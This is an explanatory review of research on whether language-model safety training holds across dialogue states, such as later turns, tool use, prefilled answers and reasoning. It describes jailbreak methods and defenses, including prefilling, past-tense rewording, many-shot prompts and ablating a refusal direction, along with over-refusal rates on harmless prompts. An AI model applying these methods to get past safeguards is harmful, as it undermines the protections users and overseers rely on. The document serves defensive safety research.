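# Does safety training generalize across dialogue states, or only across surface content?

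## What would it mean for safety training to depend on the state of a dialogue?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that offer these models as assistants also give them safety training, which is fine-tuning and reinforcement learning meant to make them decline harmful requests and ignore instructions that outsiders have planted in the web pages and documents they process. The usual test is to send one harmful message in an otherwise empty conversation and see whether the model declines. But Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* that real use runs over many turns. An assistant may also receive a harmful request midway through a job in which it can send emails or run code. If a model's training examples all come from one situation, it could have learned to decline harm in general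 or only in that situation, and a test from the same situation would not reveal which.

### One stream of tokens

A language model receives its operator's rules, its user's questions and the web pages it fetches as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the sequence so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The part of an answer that already exists is therefore input for the rest.

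Structure comes from the chat template, the fixed format into which software converts every conversation before the model processes it. The template marks each stretch of text with role tags, special tokens that show where each source's text begins and ends. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes a generic template in which one tag opens the user's turn, the instruction follows, a second tag closes the turn, and a third opens the assistant's turn, where the model starts to write. Each model family has its own tags, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents. The list of roles also varies. Google's Gemma 2 has no system role in its template, according to *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026).

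*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) uses five standard roles. The system role holds the operator's instructions, and the user role holds the person's messages. The reasoning role holds the text the model writes to work through a problem before it replies, and the assistant role holds the reply. The tool role holds whatever a program returns, such as a search result or the text of a web page.

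Roles also carry authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, puts fixed "root" rules first, then system messages, then messages from the developers who build applications, then users, then defaults that context can override. Assistant messages, tool output and quoted text have no authority. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives a shorter ranking of system, developer, user, then tool. A web page may thus inform an answer, but the model should not follow a command inside it unless a higher-ranking role has delegated authority to it. An attempt to get the model to obey such a command is called prompt injection.

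The application sets the role labels, and developers may submit "assistant" messages that the model never wrote, so a label doesn't prove where the text came from. A later section covers whether models identify roles by these labels or by how the text sounds, which Ye and colleagues examined with classifiers called role probes.

### What the training examples look like

Developers usually combine several safety training methods. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimization. These methods differ in what the model learns from.

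Supervised fine-tuning for safety trains a model on demonstrations, each pairing a harmful request x with a refusal y. It adjusts the model's weights to make the refusal more probable by minimizing −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) over the refusal's tokens yₜ. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such dataset, with about 5,000 harmful instructions and a refusal for each. A companion set adds written reasoning about why the request is harmful.

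Preference training, such as direct preference optimization, adds a bad reply to each example and raises the probability of the good reply relative to the bad one. For example, the data for *TRACE* (2026), a method for multi-turn safety, consist of 400 requests, each with a safe and a rejected reply. The safe replies include 222 distinct refusals with a median length of 14 words. None of the 400 examples is a multi-turn dialogue, and *TRACE* explicitly assumes that the result carries over to multi-turn dialogues.

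In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reply, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI uses this method with a dataset that teaches models the ranking of roles. Each task contains an instruction from a higher-ranking role and a message from a lower-ranking role that tries to get the model to break it. A short script checks whether the reply followed the higher-ranking instruction. OpenAI warns about shortcuts in this training, which are features or habits that earn reward without being the reason an answer is right. For example, a model can score well on safety by refusing everything.

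The standard safety example is one harmful user message followed immediately by a short refusal. Developers publish little of their own data, but the chat-only safety data behind Anthropic's Claude 4, discussed later, suggest that the pattern extends beyond research datasets. These examples fit two lessons, "decline harmful requests" and "decline harmful requests that arrive in the first message of a chat". Because the situation never varies, the data don't favor either lesson. What the model learns depends on how fine-tuning interacts with its earlier training, so the question needs experiments.

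### One request in five states

Dialogue state is the model's situation when it must respond, apart from what is being requested. Surface content is the wording, topic, language and format of the request. Six variables make up the state.

| State variable | In the standard safety example | Elsewhere in use |
|---|---|---|
| Turn number | 1 | Any |
| History | Empty | Small talk, earlier help, earlier refusals |
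| Speaker role | User | System, tool, text under the assistant's tag |
| Available tools | None | Email, browser, code execution |
| Stage of the task | No task under way | Some steps already done |
| Answer written so far | Nothing | A sentence, a page |

Two of these have formal definitions. Li and colleagues write the reply at turn t as rₜ = M(Hₜ₋₁ ⊕ pₜ), where M is the model, pₜ is the new message and Hₜ₋₁ is the history. The history grows by one message and one reply each turn, so every reply depends on all the earlier ones. For the last row of the table, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) defines generation depth as the number of assistant tokens after the user's prompt, so depth 0 is just before the answer begins.

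Suppose a user asks for an email that impersonates a bank to collect customers' passwords. In the standard training case, this request comes at turn 1, with nothing else in the conversation. The same sentence could also come at turn 8, after seven exchanges about ordinary marketing copy, or at turn 1 of a conversation whose system message lists an email-sending tool. It could come just after a tool returns something harmless, such as the bank's opening hours. Or the assistant's turn could already contain the first half of the fraudulent email, so the model must either continue it or break off. The request and the harm are the same in all five cases, and the model should decline or stop in each.

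Moving the request from the user's message into the tool result would be a different kind of change, because a model should not follow instructions in a tool result even when they are harmless. The right behavior would then no longer depend only on whether the request is harmful, and experiments on speaker role have to account for that.

### Three hypotheses

Under the first hypothesis, the *general rule*, safety training taught the model to decline harm wherever it occurs. The model should then refuse the bank email about equally often in all five states, with only random variation between them.

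Under the *state-bound rule*, the model learned to react to harmful text in the positions where it appeared in the training examples. Refusal should be near-certain at turn 1 and weaker in the other four cases, and how much weaker should depend on the training data. A model whose safety data included many long chats might still refuse at turn 8 but comply once it has an email tool. Internal signs that the model has detected harm should weaken along with the refusals, because the model learned to detect harm in particular positions.

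The third possibility is *recognition without refusal*. The model registers the bank email as harmful in every state, but this leads to a refusal only in some of them. The behavior looks the same as that of a state-bound rule, so refusal rates cannot distinguish the two. The internal difference still affects which remedy is appropriate, as *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) argues for encoded prompts. A model that has lost the recognition needs more or better safety data, whereas one that has kept it but no longer uses it needs the link between recognition and refusal repaired. One hypothesis need not fit every variable, since turn number might have no effect on refusal while tools weaken it.

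Generalization across surface content is imperfect too. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) found that putting harmful requests into the past tense raised the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 1% to 88% over 20 attempts. Including past-tense refusals in the training data could close the gap in GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it also led the model to refuse more harmless requests. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), which covers GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, found that past-tense attacks still succeeded 84.4% of the time overall, and that GPT-5.1's share of safe replies fell from 45.8% in the present tense to 15.8% in the past. *Mood Matters* (2026) has since extended the test to seven variants of mood, tense and voice. Because a change of tense alone can have such a large effect, a drop in refusals at turn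 8 is evidence about the effect of the turn only if the wording of the request stayed the same.

### Holding the content fixed

We can test for this dependence by keeping the content of a set of harmful requests fixed, changing one state variable and comparing the results. *The Self-Correction Illusion*, a study of whether models flag errors, has probably the cleanest version of this design. It wraps byte-identical text in different role tags, so only the role changes.

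*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) made this kind of comparison with the template itself. Meta's Llama 2-Chat gave fully harmful answers to 11.75% of 400 direct harmful requests in a minimal plain-text format, and to 2.75% of the same requests in its own chat tags. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on grade-school mathematics, which has nothing to do with safety. When training and testing both used the chat format, the rate rose from 2.75% to 11%. When they trained in the chat format and added a safety prompt only for testing, the rate was about 1%, but it was 18% when they also trained with the safety prompt. Training in the test format therefore weakened refusal far more here than training in a slightly different one. Still, training in the chat format also raised the rate in plain text, from 11.75% to 34%. These results concern the loss of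 safety, so they don't settle how models acquire refusal, but they show that the effect of fine-tuning on refusal can depend on whether the format in use matches the one from training. It is less clear which part of the format matters. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) removed template components one after another and found no single one that explained the change in safety.

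In multi-turn experiments, it is harder to vary only the dialogue history. An attacker who gets seven more turns also gets seven more attempts and usually rewords the request along the way, so the history, the number of attempts and the content all change together.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what safety training was meant to prevent. It depends heavily on the judge and on what counts as a success. Lyu and colleagues had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and counted only the 5s. Andriushchenko and Flammarion counted a request as broken if any one of 20 attempts worked, and their attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 88% with GPT-4 as judge but 65% with Llama-3 70B. A single attempt succeeded on 57% of requests. If each independent attempt had a 57% chance of succeeding on every request, 20 attempts would have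 broken practically all of them, so some requests must have been much more resistant than others. Success rates from different studies are therefore a poor basis for comparing dialogue states, and differences within one study, with the same judge and number of attempts, are a much better one.

### Looking for refusal inside the model

Distinguishing a state-bound rule from recognition without refusal requires a measurement inside the network. The best-known such measurement is the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues. At every token and every layer, a model computes a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model, averaged each group's activations at the template tokens after the instruction, and subtracted one average from the other: r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless). This gave one candidate direction per layer and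 token position, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal. To remove the direction, they subtracted from every activation x its component along r: x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx), where r̂ is r scaled to length one. Across 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing the direction made the models refuse harmful requests much less often, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including, for one model, a request to list the health benefits of yoga.

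Later work has found more than one direction related to refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, though steering a model along any of them had similar effects. More important for the three hypotheses, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Moving a harmless instruction's representation along the harmfulness direction led models to judge the instruction harmful, while moving it along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing that judgment. The paper also found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal in place, as we would expect if models recognized the harm without refusing. In their online summary,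 Zhao, Huang and colleagues locate harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and refusal at the template tokens after it, and report that deleting those template tokens significantly reduces refusal.

However, this measure relies on a refusal direction that comes from one kind of dialogue state. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses the usual method of extracting the direction from single-turn chats with a fixed system prompt. A weak reading at turn 8 could then mean that the model is no longer inclined to refuse, or that refusal now lies along a somewhat different direction. The second explanation is plausible because *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that refusal directions differ by task even when the text is identical.

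Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, dealt with this by estimating directions separately in each state and adding a matched-content test. They gave eight open models the same harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for models with tools, under five conditions, from plain conversation to an explicit instruction to act through a tool. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals fell from 94% in conversation to 10% in the tool condition. Yet on a harm direction computed from the conversations, a harmful tool request scored higher than a harmless one about 81% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Across the eight models, this ranged from 76% to 91%. At the same measured level of harm, the models were less likely to refuse when the request came with tools.

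This favors recognition without refusal over a state-bound rule, at least for tools, but with some reservations. Rodríguez and colleagues measured harm just before the first word of the answer, where its direction is close to that of refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured harm earlier, at the instruction, and found its direction almost unrelated to that of refusal in GPT-OSS (a cosine of 0.16, where 1 would mean identical). How separate the two appear may therefore depend on where they are measured. The model also may not use a signal that researchers can read from it. The conditions were not fully matched either. The instructions around each request differed, and compliance meant a tool call in one condition, while in the other a language model judged it from the text. The experiment also could not show whether the gap comes from safety training, from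 training in tool use or from something earlier.

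## Is refusal learned only for the start of an answer?

Dialogue state changes least within a single answer, where the request, history, speaker and tools stay the same and only the amount of text already written differs. If safety training taught a model to decline harm in general, the model should stop writing a fraudulent email at the fiftieth token about as readily as it declines to start one. Researchers test this by prefilling, which means they write the first part of the answer themselves, under the assistant's role tag, and let the model continue.

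### Refusals come in the first few words

*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (Yuan et al., 2024) counted where refusals occur in a model's answer. It tested two of Meta's Llama 3 chat models on 800 harmful queries, spread over six kinds of attack. The 8-billion-parameter model refused within its first five tokens 478 times, and in the other 322 cases it refused later only twice. The 70-billion-parameter model refused within its first five tokens 441 times and later only twice.

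Yuan and colleagues trace this to the training data, where words such as "sorry" nearly always come at the start of the reply. They call this pattern refusal position bias and expect it to cause two problems. The model has to decide whether to refuse from the query alone, before any harmful content exists, and it has no examples of how to stop later in a reply.

In the same year, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how far into an answer safety training changes a model at all. They took 330 harmful requests x, each with a harmful answer y from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. At every position k they gave the request and the first k − 1 tokens of that answer to two models, a safety-trained chat model and the base model behind it, and compared the probabilities the two assigned to the next token:

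D(k) = KL(π_chat(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models is zero when they make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ more. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence between the chat model and a model without safety training was high over the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the two models predicted much the same next words. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

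A second experiment shows why such a small change can be enough. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers prefilled its answers with a brief apology and the start of a refusal. For Gemma's base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models learn from ordinary writing that text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. Training can therefore make a model look safe just by making a few opening words more likely. Consistent with this, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

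The usual training methods give a model little reason to learn more than this. The probability of a harmful answer h is a product:

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

If training pushes the probability of a harmful opening to zero, the probability of a complete harmful answer is also zero, however likely the model is to continue after such an opening. Demonstrations don't teach the model to stop partway, because people don't naturally write answers that begin to help and then refuse. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own replies, and a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it has almost no chance to learn to recover from one.

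Prefilling shows the effect of the second factor. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers to these requests when it wrote the whole reply itself. When the reply began with five prefilled tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate was 42.1%. It rose to 51.5% with ten tokens and 57.0% with forty.

This test doesn't fully isolate the effect of position. A base model tends to continue a refusal that has already begun, and the same tendency leads a chat model to continue a helpful opening. A high success rate could therefore mean that the model never learned to refuse at later positions, or that it did learn but its tendency to continue the existing text was stronger. The divergence measurement favors the first explanation for these models, since it showed so little effect of safety training at later positions.

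Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that refusal depends heavily on the opening tokens. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and within six training steps the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. The model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens. They then repeated the attack with a penalty that mainly kept predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's. After the full attack, 4.6% of answers were harmful, compared with 88.9% without the penalty.

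### Training a model to stop midway

The obvious remedy is to put refusals at later positions in the training data. Qi and colleagues did this with what they call safety recovery examples, each made up of a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. Half the time k was zero, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 of these examples, along with ordinary instructions to keep it useful. The attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with five prefilled tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with forty. The divergence from the base model also rose at later tokens, so the earlier pattern wasn't an unavoidable property of long answers. The model became slightly less helpful, and its win rate against an older OpenAI model in a standard comparison fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

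Yuan and colleagues' method, decoupled refusal training, has two parts. The first resembles the recovery examples: a stretch of harmful answer of random length, followed by a safe reply. Each example then contains one switch from harm to refusal. The second part, reinforced transition optimization, trains the switch at every position. For a query q and a harmful answer h, it minimizes

−Σₜ log P("sorry" | q, h₁…hₜ₋₁)

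so that a harmful answer of 200 tokens gives 200 occasions to practice stopping. The harmful tokens serve only as context, and neither part rewards the model for producing them. The safety data came from 3,000 harmful instructions, which the researchers mixed with 60,000 ordinary ones.

On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, the average success rate across the six attacks was 70.6% with standard safety tuning and 8.8% with decoupled refusal training. On Meta's own chat version, decoupled refusal training lowered the rate from 34.9% to 2.2%.

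The most informative test was an attack that hides the request inside a code-completion task, where the harm becomes visible only as the model fills in the code. The attack succeeded 86.0% of the time after standard tuning and 88.0% when harmful prefixes alone were added. Training the model to switch to refusal at every position lowered the rate to 28.0%, and combining the two methods lowered it to 21.5%. Direct preference optimization on the same safe and harmful answers did not help against this attack. Seeing harmful text during training was therefore not enough, and the improvement seems to have come mainly from practice in stopping at each point.

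The training also increased refusals of harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of safe prompts that contain alarming words, the rate of wrong refusals rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 such prompts to the training data lowered that rate to 18.0% but raised the average attack success rate from 8.8% to 13.2%. All the training data were single-turn, so the results apply to position within an answer and don't show what happens in longer dialogues.

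In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) have since varied the position of the refusal in the training replies while keeping the rest of each reply nearly the same. They fine-tuned four base models on 256 safety examples, with the refusal sentence at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. The Llama and Mistral models complied with between 0% and 4% of plainly harmful requests, regardless of the refusal's position. The position did affect how often they answered harmless requests that looked harmful. The Llama model answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts after training with the refusal first and 60% after training with it last, while the Mistral model answered 49% and 60%. This difference fits Yuan and colleagues' worry that a decision at the first word has to rest on superficial cues in the query. The tests don't show whether the models could have stopped midway through an answer,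 because they began from an empty one.

Other training changes can also strengthen the effect of safety training later in an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses each token of 200 unsafe answers, up to position 128. Between positions 20 and 100, preference training in stages suppressed these tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard direct preference optimization, averaged over three models.

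*Any-Depth Alignment* tested this kind of training with much longer prefills, cut from harmful answers that averaged more than 3,500 tokens. After each prefill, the researchers let the model write 50 more tokens and searched them for a refusal. A version of Google's Gemma 2 with Qi and colleagues' kind of training still refused about half the time after 500 harmful tokens, while the ordinary version almost never did. But its refusal rate fell steadily as the prefill grew. The improvement was also fragile, since 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut refusals after a 100-token prefill from 90% to 10%. Claude Sonnet 4, the only closed model in the study and by now an old one, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens. Training at later positions thus seems to have extended how far into a harmful answer a model can still refuse, without removing the limit.

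### The tokens that open the assistant's turn

The template tokens between the user's request and the reply are the same in every conversation, and in the standard safety example they come right before the refusal. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models rely on these tokens to decide when to refuse.

They studied six small chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, using pairs of harmful and harmless instructions of equal length. They first looked at attention heads, the components that let a model draw information from earlier tokens. At the last position before the answer, heads tended to attend less to the instruction and more to the template when the instruction was harmful. In one Llama 3 head, attention moved from a noun in the instruction to the word "assistant" in the role tag.

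Attention to the template doesn't show that the model relies on it, so Leong and colleagues tested this directly. They ran the model on a harmful instruction but replaced some of the information that attention heads read from earlier tokens with the corresponding information from a harmless instruction. Replacing it at the template positions, in only a few important heads, shifted the model strongly toward compliance, while replacing it at the instruction positions had little effect. When they continued the template replacement while the models wrote full answers, the models complied about as often as under specialized jailbreaks, and in some cases more often, even though the request was unchanged.

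The comparison is somewhat lopsided because the template tokens already contain information from the instruction by the last step. Replacing the instruction's contribution at that step leaves this information in place. The weak effect therefore means that the model has already condensed what matters for the decision into the template tokens, not that the instruction is unimportant.

If the decision to refuse depends on the tokens that open an assistant turn, inserting them again in the middle of an answer should bring refusal back. At regular intervals, *Any-Depth Alignment* adds these tokens to a temporary copy of the unfinished answer and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those contain a refusal, the software stops the real answer. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the answer continues. The method doesn't change the model's weights.

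A second version replaces the extra writing with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations at the inserted tokens and flags harm. The researchers trained it on harmful and harmless conversations, using activations from every 25 tokens up to position 500. Its accuracy was above 99.5% across model families. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) after 500 tokens of a harmful answer, on four sets of harmful requests. For the probe, a flagged answer counts as a refusal.

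| Refusal rate after 500 harmful tokens | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Recovery training | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| Turn-opening tokens inserted | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Probe at the inserted tokens | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

With the tokens inserted, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time even after 500 harmful tokens. The probe stayed near 100% for prefills of up to 2,500 tokens, well beyond the positions in its training data. It wrongly flagged only 0.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts. The probe also kept working after fine-tuning that removed most of the recovery-trained model's refusals.

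Inserting the tokens returns the model to a state that resembles its safety training, at the start of a new turn that follows harmful text. This alone restores refusal, which is strong evidence that the trigger for refusal is tied to position. The probe results need more caution, because classification is easier with 500 tokens of harmful text and a classifier can pick up information that the model never uses. The insertion results don't depend on a classifier, and they show that the models use at least some of this information. In models with weaker safety training, such as a DeepSeek model, insertion worked less well while the probe's accuracy stayed near 100%, so some of the information was present without leading to a refusal.

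### Harm in one place, refusal in another

Zhao and colleagues sorted requests by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them, and found harmfulness encoded at the instruction's last token and refusal at the template tokens after it. Activations grouped by harmfulness at the instruction's last token and at none of the neighboring positions. At the last template token, they grouped by whether the model refused, so harmful requests it had accepted lay among the accepted harmless ones.

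In their steering test, the model was asked whether a request could cause harm and answered "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering with the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering with the refusal direction generally didn't change it.

A reader of the online summary objected that a model that answers "No" has answered the question, not refused it. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may act in a shallow way, by eliciting words that models use to refuse. If so, training may have taught models to start answers with those words more than to decide to withhold help, which would agree with Qi and colleagues' results.

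Both of those positions precede the answer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, followed harmfulness and refusal into the answer itself, using activations from its first 32 tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B they compared three kinds of successful jailbreak, which got past refusal in different ways:

- Requests that gave the model a persona left the harm signal intact before the answer but suppressed the refusal signal.
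- Requests that another model had reworded to seem innocent suppressed the harm signal, although the refusal signal was active.
- Requests disguised as code suppressed both.

Once the model began answering, the harm signal returned strongly in the persona and rewording cases, even where the model had missed the harm in the request. The refusal signal returned too, but the answer continued, and Chua and colleagues conclude that the signal came too late to stop it. Both signals stayed weaker for the code attack. These readings somewhat overstate the signals, because the researchers measured each group of answers at the token where its signal peaked.

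They then fine-tuned models so that harmful requests would activate representations of harm and refusal together, both before and during the answer. Across four attacks, the average success rate fell by a factor of 4.67 for Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 for Qwen-2.5-7B. We would expect this drop if the attacks had worked because recognizing harm no longer triggered refusal, but the training also included ordinary refusals, which may account for part of the gain.

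Studies disagree on how clearly harm can be detected from a model's activations at the answer's own tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* found that activations at the most recent token separated harmful from harmless answers much less well than those at inserted template tokens. Leong and colleagues found that probes trained on template tokens were also fairly accurate on the first 50 tokens of an answer, in the model's middle layers. When such a probe detected harm during generation, they strengthened the harm signal, which cut the success rate of one rewording attack on Gemma 2 from 94.3% to 11.9%. The results may differ because the studies used different layers and methods of measurement. Harm can be detected from the answer's tokens, but the template tokens seem to gather that information in a clearer form.

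Of the three hypotheses, recognition without refusal best explains the effect of position within an answer. If the rule for detecting harm were state-bound, the internal signs of harm should fade deeper into the answer, along with the refusals. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, those signs became clearer as the answer grew, while refusals nearly disappeared. Only the step from recognition to refusal appears to be tied to the start of the turn. But recognition can also fail, as it did for the reworded and coded requests before the answer began, and a model that relies on its first few tokens to refuse can't do so when the harm becomes obvious later.

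### Does thinking first help?

Reasoning models write out a train of thought before they reply, so they have many more tokens in which to detect harm and decide whether to refuse. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested whether the decision happens there. The researchers gave four open reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, had each model write five trains of thought per request, and drew five replies from each train of thought. Replies to the same request varied much less when they followed the same train of thought, which would not happen if the models had decided before they began to reason. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the train of thought almost completely determined whether the model refused.

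To find where the model decides whether to comply, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut off its reasoning after each sentence and sampled ten continuations from each point. They used 32 requests per model for which the outcome depended heavily on the reasoning. In a Llama model trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00, on a scale from 0 to 1, over 15 continuations each. The same openings had broadly similar effects in a second model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. For these models and requests, compliance depended on the opening words of the reasoning rather than those of the answer.

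The outcome emerged more gradually in gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI trained this model to reason about safety rules before it answers, whereas the imitation models have no documented safety training of their own. This difference in training could explain the contrast, but the models also differ in size and in how they learned to reason.

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found a second weak point, at the end of the reasoning. They trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it at every token from the request to the end of the reasoning. In models with poor safety records, the refusal score rose, stayed about as high as in safer models, and then dropped sharply over the few template tokens that close the reasoning. Safer models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

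The probe's examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its examples of compliance from ordinary chats, so it may partly measure the harmfulness of a request rather than an intention to refuse. The drop still matters for behavior. Yin and colleagues traced it to a small set of attention heads, and disabling 3% of the heads brought attack success rates below 10% in the poorly trained models. When they cut these models' reasoning short and made them answer at once, the drop shrank and the models refused more often.

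Reasoning therefore gives a model more places to refuse, but a model that refuses in its reasoning may still comply in its answer. Safety training makes a difference, since the drop was small or absent in the safer models. However, *Any-Depth Alignment* found that even gpt-oss, whose safety training covers the reasoning, refused less than 10% of AdvBench requests once the answer began with 25 harmful tokens.

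## Why does a long run of compliant examples wear refusal down?

Prefilling puts harmful text at the start of the model's answer. A prompt can also contain finished exchanges in which an assistant complies with a series of harmful requests before the real one. The model then writes its answer from the beginning, as in a standard safety training example, and only the text before the request is different.

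### Learning from examples in the prompt

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) gives the example of a list of English words with their French translations, which leads a model to translate the next English word. In-context learning usually improves with more examples. Until 2023, most models could read only a few thousand tokens at once, which limited the number of examples, but later models could read whole books.

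*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) tested whether models also learn compliance this way. Its prompts contained up to 256 examples of an assistant giving harmful answers, followed by a new request. The table shows how often Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, gave a harmful answer in four categories.

| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
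|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The rates had not leveled off even at the longest of these prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens. Models other than Claude showed the effect too. On yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models in the study, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, adopt the harmful answers.

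### The power law

Success rates reveal little when nearly every attempt fails. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that a model assigned to particular harmful answers, and found that it followed a power law:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, P is the probability of the harmful answer, and E is the average over many requests. The negative log-probability on the left side falls as the harmful answer becomes more likely. K is the floor that the curve approaches as n grows, C is the curve's height above that floor when n is 1, and the exponent α sets how quickly further examples lower the curve. When K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with intercept log C and slope −α.

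Suppose, for illustration, that C = 20, α = 0.5 and K = 0, with natural logarithms. With one example, the negative log-probability is 20, or a probability of about two in a billion. Each fourfold increase in the number of examples halves the negative log-probability. It falls to 5 with 16 examples, 2.5 with 64 and 1.25 with 256, so the probability rises to about 0.7%, 8% and 29%.

Safety training could change this curve by raising C or lowering α. If it doubled C to 40, the harmful answer would reach 8% after 256 examples instead of 64. If it halved α to 0.25 and left C at 20, reaching 8% would take 4,096 examples. When K is zero, lowering the left side to a level L takes (C/L)^(1/α) examples, so doubling C multiplies that number by a constant, while halving α squares it. If α were zero, adding examples would have no effect.

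A higher intercept therefore delays failure, which may be enough if the model accepts only short prompts. A lower exponent would make the model less responsive to the examples. Raising K would also give lasting protection, since with K at 10 the probability could never exceed about 0.005%.

### What safety training did to the curve

Anil and colleagues tracked the curve during a model's ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both raised the intercept, so harmful answers became less likely at any given number of examples. Neither lowered the exponent or significantly shifted K, so each further example still helped the attack about as much as before.

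They then trained directly against many-shot prompts. For supervised training, they paired prompts of one to ten examples with harmless replies, covering every combination of harmful and harmless questions, answers and final requests. In tests with up to 30 examples, the intercept rose again and the exponent was largely unchanged. Reinforcement learning on prompts of up to ten examples, with a smaller version of Claude 2.0, gave the same result.

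The supervised run helps explain this. After training, harmless examples no longer made a harmless reply more likely, presumably because the model was already likely to give one. Harmful examples still made harmful replies more likely, at nearly the same rate as before. Training had strengthened the model's default, but the model could still learn a different behavior from the prompt.

Combining the examples with another kind of jailbreak lowered the intercept again, so the higher intercept is also not a secure margin. But the targeted tests stopped at 30 examples, so the conclusion that such training fails with long enough prompts assumes that the line continues past that point. Anil and colleagues did see similar lines continue into the hundreds of examples on models without this training.

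### Why more examples help

Anil and colleagues also found power laws on six sets of questions unrelated to safety, covering logic, trivia and common sense. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to learn faster from the examples. They also describe a simple mechanism that would produce such a curve. If part of the network averages a signal from each example, the average settles toward a fixed value as examples accumulate. After n examples, the gap between the expected success rate and its limit is then proportional to 1/n, a power law with exponent 1. They did not test whether real models work this way. But if useful in-context learning and many-shot attacks rely on the same mechanism, whatever it is, it will be hard to suppress only the attacks.

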